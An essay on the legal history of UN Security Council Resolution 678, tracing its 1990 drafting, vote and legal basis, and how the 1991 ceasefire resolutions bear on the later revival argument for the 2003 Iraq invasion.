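# Security Council Resolution 678 and the Later Stretching of "All Necessary Means" Authorizations

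## Who may authorize force, and how such permissions are read

United Nations Security Council Resolution 678 permitted a coalition of states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The Council adopted it on 29 November 1990, nearly four months after Iraq invaded. It allowed states cooperating with Kuwait "to use all necessary means" unless Iraq met the Council's demands by 15 January 1991, and set no end date for this permission. The coalition won the war early in 1991, and a ceasefire followed. In March 2003 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia invaded Iraq, and all three relied on the 1990 resolution as legal authority. Governments and lawyers have disputed since then whether the resolution still authorized force. The same question arises for proposals, made since 2023, to let states enforce limits on AI development under a permission granted in advance.

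An authorization here is a Council decision that permits states to use force that international law would otherwise forbid. The Council's customary wording for this permission is "all necessary means", and "all necessary measures" means the same.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, a treaty signed at San Francisco on 26 June 1945, prohibits members from the "threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. A state can therefore break the rule by threatening an attack as well as by carrying one out.

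Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The right may be individual or collective, so other states may help the victim. States that use it must report to the Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. Whether a state may strike before an attack has happened is contested. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argues in an addendum to Kirgis's *Armed Force in Iraq* (2003) that the text requires an actual armed attack and that states with any other security concern must go to the Council. The United States mentioned self-defence when it reported the 2003 invasion, but the argument built on Resolution 678 relies wholly on the Charter's other exception, action by the Council under Chapter VII.

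Under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then impose measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and diplomatic relations (Article 41). Article 42 lets it take action by air, sea or land if it considers that those measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it need not try sanctions first. The Council can also act without an armed attack, because a "threat to the peace" is enough. Its power to permit force is therefore a good deal wider than any state's own right to use it.

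Council decisions also bind UN members, who agree under Article 25 to accept and carry them out. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal judicial organ, interpreted this duty in an advisory opinion on Namibia, a territory that South Africa kept governing after the UN had ended its right to do so. The ICJ (1971) rejected the view that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. It also held that a decision binds states that voted against it and states with no seat on the Council.

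An authorization to use force fits this scheme a little oddly, since it permits states to fight without requiring them to. No government had to send troops to the Gulf in 1991. But Iraq, as the target, had to obey the Council's demands, and under Article 2(5) other members could not assist a state against which the UN was taking enforcement action.

### Votes and vetoes

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Decisions on anything beyond procedure require nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". This last condition gives each permanent member a veto, so any one of them can defeat a draft that the other fourteen members support. By long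 practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a text can let it pass without endorsing it.

A draft can also fail without a veto if seven members decline to vote for it. The same voting rule applies to ending a measure, so if a resolution has no expiry date, a permanent member that wants it to continue can block a decision to end it, a power known as the reverse veto.

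### Why the Council permits others to fight

The Charter's drafters expected the Council to use forces supplied by members, not to authorize states to use force themselves. Under Article 43, members undertook to make forces available to the Council on its call, on terms to be set by special agreements. Members were also to keep national air contingents ready for urgent use. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, would help the Council plan operations and take charge of their strategic direction.

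The permanent members negotiated over the Article 43 forces between 1946 and 1948 but could not agree on their size, composition or bases. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to contribute equally, while the Western powers preferred contributions that differed in kind. The talks ended as the Cold War set in, and no state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

The Council has named a purpose and left willing states to supply and command the troops, rather than directing forces of its own. No article of the Charter explicitly describes this arrangement, but several support it. Article 42 mentions operations by the forces of members, and under Article 48 the Council may decide that only some members will carry out its decisions. The word "authorization" appears in Article 53, which forbids regional organizations to take enforcement action without the Council's authorization. Delegation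 means that the Council gives up direct control of the operation. If it directed its own forces, it could call them off, whatever the original resolution allowed. When states command the forces, the wording of the permission becomes the main limit on what they may do, and correcting it later requires a vote that one of those states may be able to veto.

Korea set the first large precedent. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and two days later, in Resolution 83, the Council recommended that members give the South the help it needed to repel the attack and "to restore international peace and security in the area". In Resolution 84, on 7 July, it recommended that they place their forces under a unified command led by the United States, asked the United States to name the commander, and allowed the force to fly the UN flag. Each resolution received seven votes, the minimum then required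 in the eleven-member Council. The Soviet Union could have vetoed both, but its delegate was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat. That autumn, after driving the attackers back, the American-led forces advanced deep into the North with support from a General Assembly resolution. The phrase about peace and security "in the area" had proved open to a broad reading, and the Council used it again in Resolution 678.

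The Council authorized force on a much smaller scale over Rhodesia. The white minority government of this British colony had declared independence in November 1965, and Britain wanted to stop oil from reaching it through the port of Beira in Mozambique, then under Portuguese rule. In Resolution 221, of 9 April 1966, the Council called on the United Kingdom to prevent the arrival of tankers reasonably believed to be carrying oil for Rhodesia, "by the use of force if necessary". It also empowered Britain to seize one named ship, the *Joanna V*, if she unloaded her oil at Beira. Ten of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour and five abstained, including France and the Soviet Union. The permission named one state, one port and one kind of cargo, which left little room for broader readings, but the Charter does not require the Council to be so specific.

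### How lawyers read a resolution

The Charter also does not prescribe any wording for authorizing force. Even whether a resolution must mention Chapter VII has been uncertain. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by the independent organization Security Council Report, devotes a chapter to the question. Much therefore depends on how resolutions are interpreted, and international law has no dedicated code for interpreting them.

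Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how to interpret treaties. A reader begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader may then use the negotiating history to confirm that meaning, or to settle it where the text is obscure. It is hard to know how much of this method applies to the decisions of a political body such as the Security Council.

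In the Namibia case, the ICJ had to decide whether certain Security Council resolutions created duties, since the Council had phrased parts of them as appeals. The Court said in paragraph 114 of its opinion that a resolution's legal consequences must be determined in each case from its terms, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions invoked and "all circumstances that might assist". It found the resolutions binding on that test, although one key paragraph only "calls upon" states to act. The Court gave weight to the preamble of an earlier resolution in the same series, in which the Council had recalled members' duties under Article 25.

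The ICJ (2010) returned to the subject in its advisory opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia. According to paragraph 94, the Vienna rules "may provide guidance", but resolutions differ from treaties. A single collective body issues them after a vote, the final text represents the view of that body as a whole, and they can bind states that had no part in the drafting. An interpreter may therefore need to examine three further kinds of material:

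- statements that Council members made when they adopted the resolution;
- other Council resolutions on the same issue;
- the later practice of UN organs and of the states affected.

The Court did not rank these materials or explain what to do when they conflict. It interpreted Resolution 1244, under which the UN had administered Kosovo since 1999, in a fairly conventional way. It read the text together with the annexes, identified the main features of the arrangement and concluded that the resolution's object was to set up a temporary administration to stabilize the territory.

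In the same opinion, the ICJ held that Resolution 1244 was still in force in February 2008, nearly nine years after its adoption, partly because it had no termination clause and the Council had not repealed it. This supports the view that resolutions do not expire through age alone. It settles less about permissions to use force, because Resolution 1244 expressly provided that the international presence would continue until the Council decided otherwise, and a UN administration was still at work in Kosovo. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer who defended the legality of the 2003 war, stated the general rule that a resolution without a time limit remains in force until the Council ends it or its purpose is achieved. Applying that rule requires establishing the resolution's purpose.

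"The Interpretation of Security Council Resolutions", published by the practitioner Michael Wood in the *Max Planck Yearbook of United Nations Law* in 1998, is the best-known scholarly treatment. Wood revisited the subject in a second article nearly two decades later. He had spent three years at the British mission in New York dealing chiefly with Council business, according to *Interpretation of Security Council Resolutions*, a post on a British legal blog (ObiterJ, 2015). He was principal Legal Adviser to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office from 1999 to 2006, including when Britain went to war in Iraq. Wood accepted the comparison with treaties in principle but thought it "highly artificial", and sometimes impossible, to apply all the Vienna rules to resolutions. The drafting is complex and partly hidden from public view, and an interpreter has to take the overall political background into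 account.

Alexander Orakhelashvili, a lecturer in law at the University of Birmingham, attacked this position in his *Submission to the Inquiry on the UK's Legal Justification*, given as evidence to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. He argued that resolutions are agreements among the states that vote for them, and that treaties also come out of messy political bargaining. The Vienna rules should therefore apply in full, since no rival set has comparable authority. On his account, the text comes first and should be read in harmony with the Charter and the Council's other resolutions. He added that statements by individual members can help confirm a meaning but cannot create one, and that the Council's failure to adopt a proposal does not prove that it embraced the opposite.

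Not all critics of the invasion share his premise. O'Connell, in her addendum to Kirgis, denies that resolutions are agreements among equals. She describes them as mandates that certain states must respect whether or not they consent, and that only the Council can enforce, modify or end. The difference matters because, under the treaty-law doctrine of material breach, a sufficiently serious violation by one party may let the others suspend or terminate the agreement. If a resolution is not a treaty, that doctrine does not automatically apply to it.

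The more weight an interpreter gives to negotiations and political background, the more a government can rely on conversations that only its own diplomats and a few others heard. A strict reading of the text avoids that problem, but it works poorly when members agreed on a phrase because each could read it differently. The Court's list in the Kosovo opinion allows either approach. Brandl's study of interpretation in practice found that interpreters use different methods and reach different conclusions, and that their disagreements about Chapter VII itself carry over into their readings of resolutions. After the Iraq dispute, *Interpretation of Security Council Resolutions under Chapter VII* (2008) still described the rules as "scarcely explored".

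### Why no court settles the matter

A domestic court would eventually choose between these readings, but the United Nations Charter gives the ICJ no general power to review what the Council does or what states do in its name. The Court can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it over its support for armed rebels.

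The other route is an advisory opinion. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 July 2010* (2010), the Court may give one on a legal question when an authorized body requests it. Article 96 authorizes the General Assembly and the Security Council to make such requests, and the Assembly may extend that authority to other UN organs and agencies, but a single state cannot request an opinion. The Council requested the Namibia opinion and the Assembly requested the one on Kosovo. Neither asked the Court about Resolution 678.

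In most disputes, each state interprets the resolution for itself, and other governments either accept that reading or protest. The Council could correct a mistaken reading by adopting a new resolution, but a permanent member that relies on the reading can veto the correction.

### The revival argument

The case for using Resolution 678 in 2003 has come to be known as the revival argument. It turns on two later resolutions. In Resolution 687, of April 1991, the Council set the terms of the ceasefire and required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In Resolution 1441, of November 2002, it gave Iraq a last chance to comply. The British Foreign Office set out the argument in a paper of 17 March 2003, and the American letter to the Council three days later took a similar line, in terms closer to treaty law: Iraq's violations had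 removed the basis of the ceasefire. Orakhelashvili, though an opponent, gives a compact account of the British version. It consists of four linked claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. The ceasefire of 1991 suspended the permission to use force in Resolution 678 and did not end it.
2. A finding by the Council that Iraq is in material breach of the ceasefire terms lifts the suspension.
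3. The Council made that finding in Resolution 1441.
4. After that finding, states needed no further decision of the Council before they used force.

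## 1990: how Resolution 678 was written and what Council members said it allowed

The claim that the 1991 ceasefire only suspended Resolution 678's authorization to use force assumes that the authorization still had a purpose after Iraqi troops left Kuwait. Whether it did depends on the text the Council adopted in November 1990 and on how the governments that negotiated it understood it.

### From the invasion to the November draft

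Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The same day, the Council adopted Resolution 660, which condemned the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw all its forces immediately and unconditionally to their positions of 1 August. According to the journal Russia in Global Affairs, fourteen members voted in favour and Yemen, which was friendly to Iraq, did not vote. Four days later, the Council imposed a trade embargo in Resolution 661. The resolution's preamble affirmed the right of individual or collective self-defence against the Iraqi attack, a phrase lawyers later argued over. During August the Council also declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void (Resolution 662) and demanded that Iraq let foreign nationals leave (Resolution 664).

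The embargo soon raised the question of force. Iraqi tankers were carrying oil down the Gulf, and American commanders wanted to seize them whether or not the Council agreed. Thomas Pickering, then the American ambassador to the UN, described the episode in ADST's *The 1991 Iraq War* (2015), part of an oral history of American diplomacy. He told Washington that he could get a resolution within 24 hours, and Washington gave him the time. He had also warned that acting without the Council would begin to break up the coalition, which included the Arab states whose troops Washington wanted in Saudi Arabia.

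In Resolution 665, of 25 August, the Council called on states with naval forces in the area to use "such measures commensurate to the specific circumstances as may be necessary" to halt shipping and inspect cargoes. Pickering recalled that the text clearly implied force without mentioning it. The Council had therefore permitted force indirectly three months before Resolution 678. Resolution 665 named the task, required proportionate measures, placed them "under the authority of the Security Council" and asked states to report to the Council and its sanctions committee.

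By mid-October the Bush administration had concluded that sanctions alone would not persuade Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, to leave Kuwait. On 29 October the Council adopted Resolution 674, which held Iraq responsible for losses caused by the occupation and warned of "further measures under the Charter" (chronology by the Institute for Palestine Studies, 1990). President Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, said in separate speeches that day that the United States was willing to use force. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called a military solution unacceptable.

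### Why the text does not mention force

Baker had wanted the resolution to mention force explicitly. In *All Necessary Means*, an extract from his memoirs, Baker (1995) recalls asking officials in October for a text that would authorize force without requiring it. He suggested "all necessary means, including the use of force". Robert Kimmitt, a senior State Department official, researched a fallback in case the Soviet Union or others objected to the last five words, and concluded that "all necessary means" alone gave sufficient authority to wage war. Baker cared less about the wording than about a large majority, because a divided vote would have helped Saddam present himself as the victim of an American and Zionist plot.

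Diana Villiers Negroponte, a historian of Baker's diplomacy, gives an account slightly different from Baker's but compatible with it in *Master Negotiator*, an extract published by Military Times in 2021. She writes that Kimmitt chose the phrase as a euphemism for military force and to leave open what force could be used. State Department lawyers thought it allowed different interpretations, including further negotiation as well as war. Both accounts show that the Americans chose a phrase that other governments could accept without voting for the word "force".

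Baker explained the plan to Gorbachev in Moscow on 8 November. The Soviet record, published in translation as the National Security Archive's *Excerpts from Record of Conversation between M.S. Gorbachev and J. Baker* (1990), shows that no written draft existed yet. Baker said the text would not mention military action, but that the Americans would state in the Council debate that it allowed force. When Gorbachev asked whether he meant that it did not exclude force, Baker answered, "More than that, allows use of force." He also said the resolution would not make the use of force automatic, meaning that states would be free to fight but not obliged to. He had probably settled the softer wording with Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, whom he had met earlier that day.

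According to Negroponte, Gorbachev proposed two resolutions during that visit, one to authorize force after six weeks and another to order the start of hostilities. Baker disliked the idea because he thought it would send Saddam a weak message, and he doubted that the Council would pass the second resolution. The plan would have let any permanent member veto the start of the war.

Gorbachev had changed his position by 19 November, when he met Bush in Paris. According to the Soviet account in the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation between M. S. Gorbachev* (1990), he now suggested a single two-tier resolution that would give Iraq an ultimatum and a last chance to think, then let states take "all appropriate measures" if Iraq refused. He proposed a mid-January deadline and said the Council would not need to adopt another resolution after it. The adopted text follows this plan closely.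 Its negotiators had considered requiring a further Council decision before any fighting but dropped the idea, so states could lawfully attack after the deadline without another vote.

Moscow did not announce its agreement immediately. A contemporary analysis from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, treated the Paris talks as having failed to secure Soviet support for a resolution on force. Negroponte dates Gorbachev's consent to late November, after Iraq's envoy Tariq Aziz had visited Moscow and offered nothing. She also says the Soviets asked for a deadline of 30 January, while Washington preferred 15 January. The Soviet request is hard to reconcile with the Paris record, unless Soviet negotiators asked for more time after the talks.

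Everyone was under time pressure. The United States held the Council's presidency for November, and Yemen would take over in December. Baker told Gorbachev that rain, Ramadan and the pilgrimage to Mecca would rule out an offensive after 1 February, and that the coalition could not keep enough troops in the Gulf until the autumn. Both Soviet records, which have passages omitted, show the leaders bargaining over when force could begin but contain no discussion of when the permission would end.

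Baker met all his counterparts from the Council's member states before the vote. He described the effort as "cajoling, extracting, threatening, and occasionally buying votes". Qian Qichen, the Chinese foreign minister, thought the sanctions on Iraq were beginning to work. Baker warned him in Cairo that a veto would seriously harm relations with Washington. In Paris, Gorbachev urged Bush to lift American sanctions on China. Governments had settled the draft in their capitals before it reached New York, and Pickering recalled few if any changes there. Much of the negotiating history therefore consists of private conversations between ministers, recorded separately by each side. Wood thought an interpreter could not ignore this kind of material, while Orakhelashvili ranked it below the text.

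### The five operative paragraphs

In the preamble to Resolution 678 (UN Security Council, 1990), the Council recalls eleven earlier resolutions by number, from 660 to 677. It notes that Iraq refuses to comply "in flagrant contempt of the Security Council" and states that it is acting under Chapter VII, without citing an article. Five operative paragraphs follow.

In paragraph 1 the Council demands that Iraq "comply fully with resolution 660 (1990) and all subsequent relevant resolutions". It gives Iraq "one final opportunity, as a pause of goodwill", to do so. Gorbachev had asked for this last chance in Paris.

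In paragraph 2, the Council authorizes "Member States co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" to use all necessary means unless Iraq fully implements the earlier resolutions on or before 15 January 1991. The paragraph does not list these states or require any of them to fight. It also does not appoint anyone to decide whether Iraq has complied fully, so in practice each government would judge for itself. If Iraq misses the deadline, the permission takes effect, and nothing in the paragraph withdraws it if Iraq complies later.

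In paragraph 3 of Resolution 678, the Council asks all states to give "appropriate support" to the operation, which could mean overflight rights, bases or money. In paragraph 4, it asks the states concerned to keep it "regularly informed" of progress. In paragraph 5, it decides to remain seized of the matter, the usual formula for keeping a subject on its agenda. A month earlier, in Resolution 674, the Council had decided to remain seized until Kuwait had regained its independence and peace had been restored "in conformity with the relevant resolutions". It could have put the same end point into Resolution 678's permission to use force.

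Set beside Resolution 665 and the Korean and Rhodesian mandates, the text has four notable gaps:

- It has no end date. The only date in it marks when force may begin.
- It gives the Council no command over the forces and, unlike the Korean mandate, does not recommend a unified one.
- It defines no military objective, such as the recapture of a particular territory, that would show when the task was complete.
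- It requires no formal reports at fixed intervals, no review and no renewed vote. The one duty is to keep the Council informed, and the Council phrased even that as a request.

Because of these gaps, the resolution's limits depended on the words "necessary" and "relevant" and on the purposes for which states could act. The gaps did not make the resolution invalid, since the Charter does not require the missing terms.

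### Two purposes in one paragraph

Paragraph 2 allows states to use all necessary means for two purposes. They may act to uphold and implement Resolution 660 and "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and they may also act "to restore international peace and security in the area". Even if the only purpose was to free Kuwait, achieving it might require strikes deep inside Iraq, so the paragraph could allow a strike on Baghdad. From 17 January 1991, the coalition bombed airfields, communications, weapons plants and bridges deep inside Iraq. The purposes determine when the fighting must stop and whether states may fight for anything beyond freeing Kuwait.

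On a narrow reading, the permission to uphold Resolution 660 and "all subsequent relevant resolutions" covers only resolutions adopted between Resolution 660 and Resolution 678. The text supports this reading well. The preamble refers to Iraq's duty to implement Resolution 660 and "the above-mentioned subsequent relevant resolutions", meaning those the Council has just listed. Paragraph 1 uses nearly the same phrase when it demands Iraq's compliance. Paragraph 2 gives Iraq until 15 January, 47 days later, to implement "the above-mentioned resolutions", which could hardly include resolutions the Council had not yet written. If "all subsequent relevant resolutions" means the listed resolutions in the demand, it is natural to assume that it means the same in the permission.

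The wide reading relies on the purpose clause in paragraph 2, which omits the word "above-mentioned" and sets no closing date. "All subsequent relevant resolutions" could therefore include any relevant resolution adopted after 660, even years later. Each new demand on Iraq would then expand the authorization without a new vote on force, as governments later argued when they applied it to the ceasefire terms. That would be a remarkable power to grant so briefly, since those who voted in November could not have known what later resolutions would require.

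Even the existing list was mixed. It included the trade and air embargoes, a condemnation of Iraqi violations of embassies in Kuwait, and rules on food aid. Resolution 669 assigned a Council committee to examine requests for help from countries hurt by the embargo. Resolution 677, adopted the day before the vote on force, required the Secretary-General to take custody of a copy of Kuwait's population register, because Iraq was trying to change the country's population and destroy its records. States could not sensibly use war to implement all of these, so "relevant" must have been meant to select among them, but the Council did not say how.

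The second purpose, restoring peace and security in the area, is harder to limit. Read narrowly, it means a return to the situation before the invasion, with Iraqi troops gone and Kuwait's government back. Gorbachev took that view on 8 November, telling Baker that the aggression must be repelled and everything should return to how it was before 2 August. Pickering later summarized the aim of "all necessary means" as the liberation of Kuwait. According to Military Times, Baker toured the region before the fighting to reassure American troops and allied leaders that the war would be limited. Bush did not intend to occupy Iraq or remove Saddam.

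Several arguments support a broader reading of "to restore international peace and security in the area." Interpreters usually assume that each part of a text adds something. If restoring peace meant only getting Iraq out of Kuwait, the phrase would add nothing to the demand for withdrawal in Resolution 660. An Iraq that withdrew with its army, missiles and chemical weapons intact might attack again, so one could say that withdrawal alone would not restore peace. The advance into North Korea in 1950 had also rested on a broad reading of almost the same phrase. The resolution does not define "the area," which might mean Kuwait and its borders, the Gulf or the whole Middle East.

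American planning suggests that officials thought this concern had some merit. Pickering told ADST that after the vote he and an aide drew up terms for an Iraqi withdrawal. UN peacekeepers would occupy a zone of thinly populated desert in southern Iraq, up to 200 miles deep. Iraq would have to keep tanks, artillery and anti-aircraft weapons out of further zones beyond it, and ground its aircraft nationwide. Officials in Washington liked the plan, but the military rejected it near the end of the war. The plan shows that Pickering, who described the aim as freeing Kuwait, also thought Kuwait's safety might require limits on Iraq's army inside Iraq. It does not show that he thought Resolution 678 allowed states to impose those limits by force, because he designed them as terms for a settlement.

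The most defensible reading is that states could use force until Iraq had left Kuwait and no longer posed an immediate danger to it. The resolution's wording also leaves some room for removing a continuing threat, but it does not plainly authorize a general campaign to disarm Iraq or replace its government. In 1990, the leaders who had to agree on that wording discussed the crisis as a matter of reversing an invasion.

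### The debate and the vote

The Council met on 29 November at the level of foreign ministers, with Baker in the chair. Baker had sought this rare arrangement because he thought the decision too important for anyone below the highest level. He regarded the resolution as the first authorization of force since Korea, although the Council had earlier given Britain a small mandate to use force at Beira. The verbatim record of the meeting is UN document S/PV.2963.

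*Security Council resolution 678 (1990)* (UN Security Council, 1990) lists twelve votes in favour. Four came from the permanent members Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, and eight from the elected members Canada, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Finland, Malaysia, Romania and Zaire. Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The resolution needed nine votes to pass, and no permanent member opposed it.

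Yemen's ambassador, Abdalla al-Ashtal, made the most precise legal objections. He called the text "so broad and vague" that its purpose went beyond enforcing the Council's earlier resolutions, and he pointed out that the states with armies in the region would decide what restoring peace and security required. He also objected that the draft was not linked to any specific article of Chapter VII. The forces would act with the Council's permission but under national flags and commanders, which he called "authority without accountability". Cuba's foreign minister, Isidoro Malmierca, said the resolution gave the United States and its allies carte blanche. Yemen suffered for its opposition when Washington later stopped more than 70 million dollars in aid and Saudi Arabia expelled Yemeni workers.

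Malaysia voted for the text but tried to limit it. Its foreign minister, Abu Hassan Omar, denied that the resolution was a blank cheque for excessive force. He said that the Council had not authorized action outside Resolutions 660, 662 and 664, which dealt with Iraq's withdrawal, its annexation of Kuwait and the foreigners it was holding. His reading was narrower than the text, which also covers the embargo and the restoration of peace in the area. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, said that the Council "has not added today to its demands". He meant that Iraq faced the same requirements as before, now backed by a threat of force.

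Baker kept the promise he had made in Moscow and told the Council that the words authorized the use of force. He said their purpose was to bring about a peaceful outcome. Shevardnadze presented the weeks until 15 January as a pause in which Iraq could still settle the crisis, and told the Council that nobody should doubt the international community's readiness to act if Iraq did not. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), he had told reporters the night before that the resolution "permits the use of force" and that Moscow still hoped for peace. Qian said China could not support wording that allowed military action, but did not want to oppose a resolution demanding that Iraq comply with Resolution 660.

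These speeches establish that "all necessary means" included force. The American and Soviet ministers said so, China abstained for that reason, and the opponents objected to it. The speeches are less conclusive about the purposes for which force could be used. Al-Ashtal had a reason to exaggerate the reach of a text he wanted to defeat, so his description is weak evidence of what the majority intended. It is good evidence, however, that members knew of the wide reading when they voted, and they adopted the text without ruling that reading out.

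Hurd's and Abu Hassan's statements carry more weight because both governments voted in favour. Under the ICJ's Kosovo opinion, interpreting a resolution may require examining such statements, but they do not set a binding limit. Abu Hassan spoke only for Malaysia, and his list left out resolutions that the text plainly includes. Hurd was talking about demands on Iraq, and the Council could have left those unchanged while permitting states to fight for a wider purpose. But it would be odd for a British minister to reassure the Council that way if he thought it had just authorized a campaign for aims it had never put to Iraq.

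Washington took a similarly strict view of the demands during the pause. Several Council members and the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, wanted to pursue negotiations. Pickering told them they could talk to Saddam but not go outside the "four walls" of the Council's resolutions, which required Iraq to leave Kuwait with nothing in return. He worried about a deal that would reward Iraq with two Kuwaiti islands or the Kuwaiti part of a shared oil field. Baker met Aziz in Geneva on 9 January for six and a half hours without reaching an agreement. Congress then voted to let the president use force to implement Resolution 678, and the bombing began two days after the deadline.

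### Article 42, Article 51 or neither

The Council had cited Chapter VII without naming an article, so lawyers had to work out which power it had used. The *American Journal of International Law* published much of the argument in 1991.

One answer was Article 42, under which the Council may take military action to maintain or restore peace. In an article published in January of that year, Thomas Franck and Faiza Patel argued that the Charter had replaced the older law of war with police action under the Council's authority. They considered self-defence a temporary right that gives way once the Council takes charge. They thought the Council could act even without Article 43 agreements on forces, by calling on willing states to enforce its decisions.

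Relying on Article 42 raises two difficulties. First, the article requires the Council to consider that measures short of force would be inadequate or have proved so, and Resolution 678 does not expressly make that finding. The embargo was less than four months old, and China thought it was starting to work. Second, the Charter's drafters expected the Council to direct any military action, and it directed none under Resolution 678. Those who rely on Article 42 can reply that it prescribes no particular wording for the finding, and that the resolution's preamble records Iraq's refusal to comply "despite all efforts by the United Nations". They can add that Article 48 lets the Council entrust action to only some members.

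Other lawyers saw the war as collective self-defence under Article 51. Eugene Rostow, a former American official, argued that the Council had endorsed a right that Kuwait and its allies already had. Oscar Schachter, a Columbia University professor who had worked in the UN's legal department, also thought Resolution 678 was consistent with that right, though he did not think the question was clear-cut. The wording partly supports them. The Council gave its permission to states "co-operating with the Government of Kuwait", which describes the victim of an attack and its helpers, and it had already affirmed their right of self-defence in Resolution 661.

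Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence only until the Council has taken "measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". If the embargo counted as such a measure, the right had lapsed in August, and the coalition needed the Council's permission to attack. Schachter did not think the Council could have meant to take away Kuwait's right by imposing sanctions on its attacker, particularly when it affirmed the right in the same resolution. His answer is persuasive on Resolution 661, but it does not explain why the Council needed to authorize states to attack if they already had a full right to do so, or why the authorization began only on 15 January.

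The negotiations suggest that Article 51 was not the sole legal basis for the resolution. Baker told Gorbachev that many people in Washington wanted to rely on it because they feared the UN would restrict them, and that Bush had resisted the same advice over the naval blockade in August. Gorbachev asked the Americans not to rely on Article 51, first in Moscow and again in Paris, where he told Bush that they must clearly act within the UN framework. The Soviet Union supported the resolution on that understanding. Because the text omitted article numbers, governments with different legal theories could all vote for it.

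Burns Weston, a law professor at the University of Iowa, doubted that either article fitted. He thought four defects made the resolution's legitimacy precarious: its uncertain legal basis, the pressure that great powers had put on Council members, the lack of any restriction on the force permitted, and the haste with which the Council had given up on sanctions. He accepted that Iraq's aggression called for a response, but he objected that the Council had handed the operation to the United States without keeping responsibility for it, which he thought set a "dubious precedent". Most of his objections concern how the Council used its power, and a resolution can be unwise or badly controlled and still be lawful. The broader view, that Chapter VII as a whole allows the Council to authorize willing states, explains the text best, because it requires neither a UN command nor an existing right of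 self-defence.

How long the permission lasted depends on its legal basis. Self-defence ends when the defenders have repelled the attack and removed any immediate danger of another, and it must remain necessary and proportionate throughout. If Resolution 678 merely endorsed self-defence, the states' authority to fight would have expired soon after Kuwait was free. A separate authorization under Chapter VII lasts until its stated purposes are fulfilled, unless the Council ends it sooner. Anyone who wanted to rely on Resolution 678 years after the war therefore had to treat it as a separate authorization and show that "peace and security in the area" had not yet been restored.

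## 1991: the ceasefire and whether it ended the permission to use force

The Security Council dealt with Resolution 678 twice in the five weeks after coalition troops freed Kuwait. In Resolution 686, it temporarily kept the permission to use force in effect. In Resolution 687, it declared a formal ceasefire but did not say whether the permission had ended. The revival argument begins with the claim that the ceasefire only suspended the permission.

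### How the war stopped

The ground offensive lasted 100 hours. President Bush halted it on the evening of 27 February 1991, Washington time, without waiting for a Council decision. On 3 March General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander of the coalition, agreed a ceasefire on the ground with Lieutenant General Sultan Hashim Ahmad of the Iraqi defence ministry. By then coalition troops held part of southern Iraq but had not gone on to Baghdad.

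British leaders attributed this restraint to the limits of the mandate. Mills and Trapp's *Submission to the Iraq Inquiry* (2010), a legal argument against the 2003 war, collects several of their statements. Sir David Hannay, the British ambassador to the UN, told a closed Council meeting on 14 February 1991 that Britain sought "the liberation of Kuwait, no more and no less". General Sir Peter de la Billière, who had commanded the British forces, told a parliamentary committee in May that going further would have meant "stepping outside those limits". Asked in January 1993 whether he regretted not having been tougher on Saddam Hussein two years earlier, the prime minister, John Major, replied that the coalition had enforced its UN mandate and that "we had no legal authority to do more".

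The UN's chief lawyer, Carl-August Fleischhauer, similarly thought Resolution 678 did not cover destroying Iraq's military capability or removing its leaders. Fry's *Remaining Valid*, a 2007 article defending the legality of the 2003 invasion, mentions this opinion but gives other likely reasons why the United States stopped: it wanted to keep its Arab partners, expected Iraqis to overthrow Saddam themselves and remembered Vietnam. The halt alone is therefore weak evidence of what the law allowed.

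The statements are better evidence, though Major was answering a charge of weakness, and citing a legal limit was a convenient defence. They also concern what states could do in February 1991. A supporter of the revival argument can accept all of them and reply that states could use the old permission to enforce the new disarmament duties imposed on Iraq in April.

### Resolution 686: an interim permission

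The Council adopted Resolution 686 on 2 March by eleven votes to one. Cuba voted against, and China, India and Yemen abstained. In paragraph 1 the Council affirmed that its twelve earlier resolutions on the crisis "continue to have full force and effect".

Paragraphs 2 and 3 contain eight demands. Iraq had to cancel its annexation of Kuwait, accept liability in principle for the damage, free the civilians it had detained and begin returning stolen property. It also had to stop hostile acts, send commanders to arrange an end to the fighting and release prisoners of war. Finally, it had to help locate mines and any chemical or biological weapons in Kuwait, in the parts of Iraq where coalition troops were, and in nearby waters. The Council did not yet require Iraq to give up its weapons programmes.

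In paragraph 4, the Council recognized that paragraph 2 of Resolution 678, which contained the permission to use force, would "remain valid" during "the period required for Iraq to comply with paragraphs 2 and 3". According to Lobel and Ratner (1999), in *By passing the Security Council*, the first American draft went further and affirmed the coalition's right to "resume offensive combat operations" if Iraq did not meet every demand. Other members objected, and the Council settled for a reference back to Resolution 678.

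Members knew they were voting to extend the permission to use force. Pickering told the Council that the permission would clearly remain in effect until Iraq had complied. Cuba complained that the text repeated, "with almost sick emphasis", that Resolution 678 remained in force. Lobel and Ratner report that China and India abstained because they disagreed with the extension. When the Council turned to a lasting ceasefire a month later, it therefore had a recent example of wording that explicitly kept the permission in effect.

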